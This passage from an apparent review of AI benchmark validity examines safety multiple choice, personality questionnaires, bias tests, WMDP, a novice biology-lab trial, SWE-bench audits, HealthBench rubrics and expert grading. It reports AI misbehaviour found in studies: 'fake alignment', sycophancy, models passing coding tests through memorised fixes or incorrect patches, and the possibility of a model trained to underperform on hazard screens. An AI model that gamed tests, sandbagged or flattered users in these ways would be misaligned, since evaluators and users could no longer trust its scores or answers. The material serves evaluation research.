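| Baichuan2-13B | 66% | 84% | 45% | 100% |
| MOSS-SFT | 52% | 58% | 11% | 95% |
| Average of 14 | 76% | 82% | 51% | 95% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that many of these models had memorised the style of a safe answer without learning what makes an answer safe, and they call this fake alignment. They included the science questions to rule out the simpler explanation that the models were bad at multiple choice.

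The control is weaker than it looks because a model passed a safety question only if it chose correctly in every order of the options, and Wang and colleagues describe no such rule for the science questions. If a question has two options and appears in both orders, a model that guesses at random passes 25% of the time, and a model that always picks the first option never passes. MOSS-SFT's 11% may therefore reflect a tendency to pick the same position more than any preference for harmful replies. Because the rule combines the orders into a single pass or fail, the score does not separate unstable answers from bad judgement.

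The open-ended scores are also flawed, because the judge, GPT-4, checked only whether a reply contained harmful content, so a model could pass by refusing everything. Nearly all the models scored close to 100%, so the scores barely distinguished them. Baichuan2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the same on the open-ended test but differed by 51 points on the multiple-choice version.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the two scores need not rise together. They trained two of the models on the questions, using the text of the safe options as answers. Both models then scored 100% on the open version, but on multiple choice one gained 12 points and the other lost 4. The experiment is a version of Cronbach and Meehl's coaching test. Since the models had seen the answers, their perfect open scores don't show how well they would do on new questions.

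Whether free replies or forced choices are closer to the construct depends on what the model will do. For a chatbot, the free reply is the behaviour of interest, and a model that always replies safely is safe in that respect even if it can't pick the safe option from a list. Wang and colleagues point out that a model acting on its own has to choose between possible actions, and the choice format may be more realistic there.

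In *SC-Safety*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that multiple choice misses failures that appear later in a conversation. Their benchmark for Chinese-language models has 4,912 pairs of open questions, each with a follow-up. In their main example, two models answer a multiple-choice question about a dangerous experiment on people, and both choose "controversial". When the user then asks for instructions for a similar experiment, one model refuses and the other supplies them. Models that choose the same answer can therefore behave differently, but one example can't show how often this happens.

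Freer conversation made scoring harder and less reliable, unlike in the political texts, where the scorers only had to find a stance. Xu and colleagues compared automatic scores on a three-point scale with the majority verdict of three people, using replies from a model that gave relatively many risky ones. The scores were identical in 77% of cases. In 15% they were two points apart, so one score indicated a serious risk and the other indicated none. Trained raters, including the psychiatrists in Jafari's study, can also disagree most when judging harm.

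### Personality questionnaires

Another way to measure a tendency is to ask the model about it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models two questionnaires written for people. One covers the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other covers self-regulation. They varied the system prompt and the amount of randomness and repeated the runs, which gave 27 answers to each item.

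The questionnaires did well by the standard of premise 2. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced the variability of Big Five scores by 40% and of self-regulation scores by 45%. The traits also correlated with each other much as they do in people.

Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model decided how many cards to turn over for a growing reward at a growing risk. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model about a moral dilemma, asked again after a user had stated the opposite view, and recorded whether its answer changed. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found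 in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Models were also told to adopt an agreeable personality. Their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy hardly changed in the main analysis. A developer who used the questionnaire to check such an instruction would have concluded that it worked.

This comparison involves more than response format, because the behavioural tasks were about as constrained as the questionnaires. Turning over cards and switching answers are both narrow responses that software can score. The evidence favours observing what a model does over asking it to describe itself, and designers can do this in a constrained format. For example, a sycophancy test that counts switched answers needs no judge.

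The human comparison also assumes that traits mean the same thing in a model as in a person. If "agreeableness" does not name any single property of a language model, a questionnaire has nothing to measure or mismeasure, and there is no reason to expect the links with behaviour seen in humans. Results also differed between models. In the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the same direction as in humans, which was better than chance. Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models, although the 2026 study with the multitrait-multimethod table, which covered 25 models, also reports a gap between self-reports and behaviour.

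### Social bias in short and long texts

Evaluators often measure social bias with very short items. *BBQ* (2021), a set of 58,492 items about stereotypes, gives the model a short scene and a question about the people in it. In half of the items, the scene leaves out the information needed to answer, and the correct option is that the answer is unknown. The format therefore allows the model to decline, unlike the Political Compass Test.

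A wrong answer on a forced-choice item is hard to interpret. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks a question that the passage doesn't answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* notes that a biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. A developer could improve the score just by improving the model's reading comprehension.

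*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compares BBQ with a test in which models continue a similarly ambiguous scene in their own words. Models that chose "unknown" more often on BBQ did not write more neutral continuations in English or Korean, and the two tests' bias scores were not positively related either. In Korean, both relationships were slightly negative, but that could easily be chance, given *p*-values of 0.033 and 0.048 across four comparisons.

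Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for gender and occupation. Their short tests used the probabilities a model assigns to words, for example to check whether "he" or "she" words are more likely to follow "accountant is". In the long-form tests, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for learners of English, with 30 or 64 texts for each of 40 occupations. Software classed each text as being about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns.

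Let *m* be the share of a model's texts about an occupation that feature a man, and *f* the share that feature a woman. The researchers averaged two quantities over the occupations:

skew = average of (*m* − *f*)

distance from parity = average of |*m* − *f*|

A model that wrote only about men in the 20 mostly male occupations and only about women in the 20 mostly female ones would have a skew of 0, the best possible score, and a distance from parity of 1, the worst. A third measure recorded how closely the texts matched stereotypes. These measures capture different constructs, all called "bias", in the same set of stories.

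The short tests had no sampling error, because the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model, but they were still a poor guide to bias in the long texts. Of three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three short tests. On the long texts, it was the least biased in two of the nine combinations of measure and writing task, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Each comparison included only three models and could have missed a moderate relationship, but the results give no reason to choose a model by the short tests.

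Lum and colleagues also found that results on the long-form tasks agreed little with each other. A model could be comparatively fair in stories but not in language exercises. Realistic tasks therefore didn't provide a general measure of bias, and the researchers recommend a separate test for each use. Röttger and colleagues similarly advise making local rather than global claims about a model's values.

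Free writing can be scored reliably by counting pronouns. The count requires no judgement, and repetition reduces sampling error. With 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of the skew is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The design combines low cost, good reliability and a realistic task, which is impossible according to premise 4.

The count can miss bias. For example, it would not detect that a story features a female surgeon but treats her as an oddity. Newer benchmarks elicit longer answers. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the questions average about 60 words and most models' answers average over 300. In answers that long, a model can state or undermine a stereotype in ways that no word list would catch, so scoring them requires reading them.

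### Tests of hazardous knowledge

A constrained answer format that prevents refusal is an advantage in a test for dangerous knowledge. Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, so a model may give no answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. Refusal is irrelevant to what this test measures, although it would be part of the construct in a test of conduct.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses this advantage. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that experts wrote at a cost of over $200,000. (*ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists 3,668, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.) The software records whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, so the model cannot decline to answer.

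Because a public benchmark cannot contain the most dangerous facts, the writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but they do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

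To check the proxy, they privately gave two models 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested each model before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Both times, its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, which supports generalising from mild questions to sensitive ones. However, the withheld questions had the same format, so the check can't show that a model's ability to choose correct options predicts whether it can give usable help.

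The same procedure cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, near the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by only 1.5 points. A low score like this needs scrutiny because the knowledge might still be present but hidden. Li and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answer from the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. This is useful evidence that the knowledge was gone, though a stronger method might have recovered more.

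The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory practice. It covers methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model, reports that the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Each question asks for every correct statement in a list, with no partial credit. If the list has five statements, guessing succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for a question with four options and one right answer. Virology experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

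### A laboratory trial with novices

Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, that tested whether these models also help beginners in a laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group could use the internet without language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

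The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The scoring was highly objective, because staff who didn't know which group a sample came from measured it with instruments against fixed thresholds. The result was still imprecise, because only nine people succeeded. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

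Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with language models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. The corresponding estimate for the core sequence is 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

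The groups differed more clearly in partial progress than in pass marks. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with language models reached 21 of them. But getting further through a task is not the main concern if nearly everyone still fails to finish it.

High benchmark scores may have failed to translate into completed work for several reasons. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Two in five participants with language models never uploaded an image. The models also caused some of the shortfall by often giving wrong answers on the task that required work with DNA sequences. Some of the skill needed was manual and visual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

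The trial measures what untrained people achieve with a model's help, which is a different construct from the model's knowledge of virology, and it weakens the inference from one to the other. It does not show that the models lacked this knowledge or that tests of it are invalid as measures of knowledge. It also does not show that the risk is small, because the interval includes more than a doubling, the participants had only a four-hour introduction to using language models, and the models were those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A real attempt would be harder, though, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

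Such a trial can't replace a benchmark either. The participants averaged 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total, for one comparison, whereas a developer can run WMDP on a new model in an afternoon. The trial also doesn't rank the models, because participants could switch freely between them.

### Proxy tests as screens

Forced-choice tests may still be good enough to rule danger out. This only requires that a dangerous model almost never gets a low score, even if scores don't correlate closely with real harm across all models.

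Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a screen flags 95% of those along with half of the harmless ones. About 1% of the models it clears are dangerous, down from 10% before the test, but so are only 17% of those it flags. Clearing a model is therefore very informative, while flagging one mainly gives the developer a reason to run a more expensive test. If the screen catches only 60% of the dangerous models, 8% of those it clears are dangerous, so a clear result offers little reassurance.

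Multiple choice suits this use better than it suits ranking. Its best-known faults, clues in the options and lucky guesses, mostly raise scores, so they cause false alarms, which cost money, but seldom make a knowledgeable model look ignorant. The stricter format of the Virology Capabilities Test can understate what a model knows, since a model that knows four of five statements gets nothing. The expert score shows the same problem, since a working virologist who gets 21% is plainly capable of virology. A model's score of 20% therefore can't rule out that capability.

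A low score can show that a model is safe only if causing the harm requires the tested knowledge. If the model can look up what it doesn't know, a test without internet access will underestimate what it can do. The model must also give its best answers. Scoring the answer letter that the model rates most likely gets around refusals, but it would not get around training that had taught the model to prefer wrong letters on such questions. Finally, the model that people use must be the one that was tested, which is hard to guarantee when anyone can download a model and retrain it on the missing material.

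Screening also stops working once a model outscores experts on every proxy, because its developer no longer has a low score to rely on. The developer then has to show either that safeguards keep the knowledge from users or that users could do little with it. The second claim needs trials like Hong's, with current models and several times as many people.

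## Scoring extended work by automatic tests, rubrics and experts

A benchmark can let a model work freely for hours and still score the result by a rigid rule. In a software benchmark, the model may change any part of a program, but the score depends on whether the changed program passes a fixed set of checks. The task is real work, and a second run of the same checks should give the same mark. Such a benchmark could therefore be an exception to premise 4, that no affordable design gives both reliability and validity, but only if the checks separate good work from bad.

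### How unit tests score a patch

SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a developer later fixed in a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The pull request included unit tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Software then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

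Automatic tests avoid the main difficulty of exact match. Programmers can fix the same fault in many ways, so nobody could list every correct patch, but a test can accept any patch that makes the program behave as required. However, developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to judge other people's. A test may require a detail of the original fix that doesn't matter, or may miss a case that does. Running the tests again on the same patch repeats either error.

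### Tests that reject correct patches

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. When progress on that set slowed, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

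The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. One task is to make type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data it expects, appear in a diagram. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover all three faults that the original pull request fixed. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

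Selecting tasks that a model fails raises the share of flawed ones, as it did with the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the 82 flawed ones are about 16% of it if all the others are sound. That is still higher than the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The audit was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because a model will usually appear to solve a task whose tests accept wrong patches.

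A faulty test can even reward memory more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release in which the project's developers had introduced it. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions word for word.

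After this audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of that benchmark. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

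If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Memorization could explain some of these passes, and lenient tests others. The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Deciding whether a test checks enough takes judgement, so assessing the tests reintroduced the disagreement that automatic scoring was meant to avoid.

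*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the whole set, reports somewhat fewer faults and estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That range covers tasks that are ambiguous or have overly narrow tests, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with an estimate that also includes tasks with overly lenient tests.

### Wrong patches and an agent that does nothing

The opposite error, accepting bad work, also affects SWE-bench Verified. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite research by Yu and colleagues in which models passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without writing a correct patch. They report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong. A small share of wrongly passed tasks can change the rankings this much because the leading models' scores are close together.

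Adding tests catches more bad patches but can reject good ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks, then examined 100 patches that passed the original tests and failed the new ones. The basic logic was wrong in 47 of them, and another 35 handled the main case but missed less common ones. However, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the original fix. A designer therefore has to balance the risk of accepting bad patches against the risk of rejecting good ones, and rerunning the tests doesn't reveal either error.

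The clearest failure of this kind comes from τ-bench, which tests whether a model can serve customers while following a company's rules. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The model should recognise this and leave the booking alone. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking alone, and Zhu and colleagues found that one returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a system built on GPT-4o.

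That 38% would be the same on every run, so the do-nothing agent has perfect test-retest reliability. It also outscored several much newer models in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used 50 of the airline tasks. GPT-5 scored 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%, though Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%.

These low scores suggest that the impossible tasks do test something. A model that makes a forbidden change should fail, and a customer would want it to. But combining these tasks with the possible ones makes the total hard to interpret, since 30% could come from a cautious but incompetent model or a capable but careless one. Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't help, because active models can fail tasks that the idle agent passes. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would help, and so would requiring the model to explain its refusal.

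Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks of this kind. They distinguish task validity, which holds if only a model with the intended capability can complete the task, from outcome validity, which holds if a positive score means that the model completed it. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, a system could score 100% without completing any task.

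### What maintainers would merge

A patch that works may still be useless to a project's maintainers, who also want code they can read and change later, with its own documentation and tests. Their decision to merge a patch (accept it into the project) is therefore a natural way to judge whether passing a benchmark means anything in practice.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has made this comparison twice. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, none was fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. Only one of those four got the core function wrong, but all four lacked adequate tests, and three had gaps in their documentation. METR estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the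 time a person needed for the whole task.

With only four passing patches, finding none mergeable is compatible with a true merge rate of about half. The reviewers were also METR's own staff. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

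The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. This is a rare measurement of how reliable maintainers' decisions are as a criterion. Some of the disagreement may have other causes, since standards can change over time and the maintainers couldn't use their usual automatic checks. Still, a benchmark that matched their current decisions perfectly would have to reject some code that other maintainers had accepted.

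To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. On average, the merge rates were 35 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject acceptable patches by models as often as those by people. It is also imprecise, since a sample of 47 is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 54% to 80%. Those limits would make the adjusted gap about 16 or 29 points, so a gap remains across the whole range.

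Changing the criterion may also change which model looks best. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
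| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when the models are scored by tests but level with the weakest model when they are scored by maintainers' decisions, mainly because its code was less tidy. The individual figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. They are stronger evidence that the tests overstate all five models' abilities than that GPT-5 should rank at the bottom.

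METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises after getting comments. Better instructions might have prevented much of the untidy code, and the newest model in the comparison dates from 2025.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which checked whether a test could reject a correct patch, because METR checked only whether the tests had rejected correct patches written by models. A flawed test affects scores only when a model writes a correct patch that the test rejects, which happens more often with strong models. METR's sample was also small and not random.

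Whether maintainers merge a patch is also an imperfect measure of its quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. Maintainers also leave patches unmerged for reasons unrelated to quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests and finds that workflow and timing contributed, as did failed tests and incomplete fixes. The right tests show whether code runs as intended better than maintainers can, but maintainers notice qualities that nobody has written a test for.

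### Medical advice scored with a rubric

Medical advice can't be run like code to see if it works. Multiple-choice benchmarks avoid this problem, so scorers could not disagree about GPT-4o's 85% on the medical questions that Cavalin and colleagues used. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead has models write free responses to realistic conversations and scores the responses with a rubric, a written list of criteria.

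According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the share of available points that the response earns.

A physician could write the criterion "asks what other medicines she takes" for the patient who asks whether to take her new tablets with food. The model is never given the rubric, so the criterion provides no hint, unlike an option in a multiple-choice item.

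The rubrics revealed weaknesses that an average would hide. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages, and they were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. On the warfarin question, a model that usually asks about other medicines will sometimes fail to ask and miss the danger.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which uses HealthBench's rubrics to score Google's AI-written search summaries, reports that physicians checked the scoring with 60,896 grades on 29,511 graded responses, or about two per response. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, the mean of one F1 score for "met" and another for "not met". The F1 for "met" is the number of criteria that both scorers mark as met, divided by the average number that each marks as met. The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way.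 The two pharmacists who each passed 90 of 100 notes and agreed on 86 would get 83/90 for passes and 3/10 for fails, so their macro-F1 would be 0.61, compared with 0.50 for random marking at the same pass rate.

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a physician by this measure. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that it matched or exceeded the physicians' average agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes and never fell into the bottom third. But the physicians' grades cover only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. The check is therefore weaker evidence about these conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of the score.

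Physicians don't always agree about criteria either. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 matched yes-or-no decisions and describes their agreement as substantial but uneven. Agreement was often lowest for plausible responses that omitted something, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. If the warfarin note says "have your blood checked soon", one physician may count that as recommending an early test and another may not. Some of the disagreement may reflect experience, since most of the first group were residents and most of the second were attending physicians.

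Generosity of this kind can lead a generous reader and a strict one to different totals even when both apply the same rubric carefully. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations also from China, GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.920 on criteria that describe faults but 0.768 on criteria that describe good content. The physicians gave credit for good content more often than GPT-5 did.

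Graders using a medical rubric can also agree that the warfarin response tells the patient to call her doctor, but the rubric can't record whether she understands the advice or makes the call. Benchmark designers sometimes have another language model play the user, which makes longer conversations practical to test. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared such simulated users with real people from four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. A model's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations underestimated models' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and they were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. These results don't prove that simulated patients mislead in the same way, but a medical benchmark that uses simulated patients needs to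 compare them with real ones.

### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can also judge a piece of work as a whole. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

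To score a model, other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank unlabelled products, one made by a professional and the rest by models. They need no rubric and can take anything into account. On a public subset of 220 tasks, they rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products as good as or better than the professional's, the highest share among seven models.

Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained to make these comparisons agreed with the experts on 66%. If each comparison had two equally likely outcomes, chance agreement would be 50%, and these figures would correspond to kappas of 0.42 and 0.32. After this correction for chance, the gap between the two figures looks larger, and the experts' agreement with each other looks modest.

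The win rate is much more stable than a single verdict because it averages many of them. Each model produced three versions of every product, and three experts graded each version, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The win rate's standard error from this sampling would be about 1 point if all the comparisons were independent, and about 3 points if all nine comparisons on a task always came out the same way. However, a comparison took over an hour, so scoring one model required about 2,000 hours of expert time. Because the design needs so much expert time, it is weak grounds for rejecting Premise 4.

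Cheaper judges may come close to the level of agreement between human experts, though the evidence is thin. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three small commercial models to compare products for GDPval tasks. The models agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons, and one of them matched human experts on 23 of 32 (72%). Experts agree with each other about as often, but with only 32 comparisons, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

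An overall verdict also combines qualities that a buyer may want to judge separately. Layout is part of a designer's job, but it matters less to someone who needs a correct tax calculation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as layout and slide design, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, it made fewer formatting errors and its win rate rose by 5 points. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

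GDPval also simplifies the work by supplying all the context in the request and giving the model one attempt, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client wants. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context. A high win rate therefore supports the claim that a model can complete well-specified tasks on a computer, which is narrower than the claim that it can do someone's job.

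### What a rubric gains and loses

*RubricsTree* (2026) compares a system that scores health advice on yes-or-no criteria with a method that scores each response as a whole. With the yes-or-no criteria, agreement rose from 0.291 to 0.876 in intraclass correlation with six medical experts, and from 0.431 to 0.787 in kappa. The system's developers made the comparison, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

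The criteria must also be specific. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that leaves most of the judgement to the scorer. Vague wording can lead scorers to interpret the same rubric differently or to rely on their general impression.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests that language-model judges can score consistently with a good reference answer, even without detailed criteria. The judges agreed at an intraclass correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 on questions with a rubric, but at only 0.466 on essays without one. The essays may have been of similar quality, which would lower the coefficient however careful the judges were, so this contrast probably overstates the rubric's effect. A fairer test removed the criteria but kept the same questions, responses and official answers. Agreement barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888,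 although scores rose by about 7% of full marks. Such a reference answer exists for a legal or medical problem with a settled solution, but not for every piece of advice.

A rubric ignores whatever its criteria don't mention. Suppose that 70% of the variance in the quality of warfarin notes comes from features that the criteria cover, and 30% comes from unrelated features, such as whether the note is clear enough for a busy doctor. If the rubric were scored without error, its scores would have a correlation of √0.70, or 0.84, with quality. With a reliability of 0.90, this correlation, which is the rubric's validity, falls to 0.79. An expert's overall mark can take all the features into account, but it is less consistent. If its reliability is 0.50 and its errors are purely random, its validity is 0.71. Averaging two experts' marks raises the reliability to 0.67 and the validity to 0.82. In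 this example, the rubric is more valid than one expert and slightly less valid than two.

Rubrics may also reward length. Suppose the warfarin rubric gives four points for naming the interaction, four for an early blood test and two for listing signs of bleeding, and subtracts four for telling the patient to stop her warfarin. A three-page note that lists as many precautions as possible will probably get all ten points. A note that gives only the interaction and the blood test in two clear sentences will get eight, although a doctor might be more likely to act on it. Criteria that subtract points for faults can offset this only if somebody writes one against burying the important point. In the HealthBench rubrics that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 70% of the criteria describe content to include and 30% describe content to avoid. These proportions allow a bias towards length, but they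 don't show how large it is.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tests the choice by having experts assess professional work both with rubrics and by comparing pairs. Its results favoured comparison, which took about 40% as long as rubric scoring. At that rate, two overall judgements in the example above would take less time than one rubric score and be more valid. But *JudgmentBench* warns against endorsing comparison uncritically, because experts may compare quickly by relying on shortcuts. The saving also disappears when a language model applies the rubric, because running the model costs very little.

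*SurveyLens* (2026) provides evidence of such shortcuts. Experts compared long literature surveys separately on outline, content and references, and their verdicts on content seemed to depend partly on section titles and headings. If experts share this habit, averaging more of them will make the result more stable without removing the bias, and the assumption of purely random error in the example above overstates their accuracy.

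Law may need both methods. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models mark legal answers, suggests that weighing arguments and being persuasive may be hard to score with criteria fixed in advance. It proposes testing hybrids in which a rubric supplies most of the mark and an overall judgement or a comparison supplies a limited part. For the warfarin note, the rubric could decide whether the advice is safe, and a pharmacist could compare the safe notes for clarity. Disagreement about clarity would then not affect the more important judgement of safety, though the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give clarity.

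## Language models as scorers of free responses

GDPval's experts needed about 2,000 hours to score one model, but a language model can apply a medical rubric to thousands of responses at little cost. If language models scored free responses as well as experts do, premise 4, that no affordable design gives both reliability and construct validity, would be false. Designers would then have little reason to use four-option multiple-choice questions.

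To replace experts, a language model judge has to agree with qualified people at a rate clearly above chance and give a response the same mark if it scores that response again later. Its marks should depend on the substance of a response, not its style. They should also remain valid after developers start training models on them, since those models will learn whatever the judge rewards.

### Agreement with people

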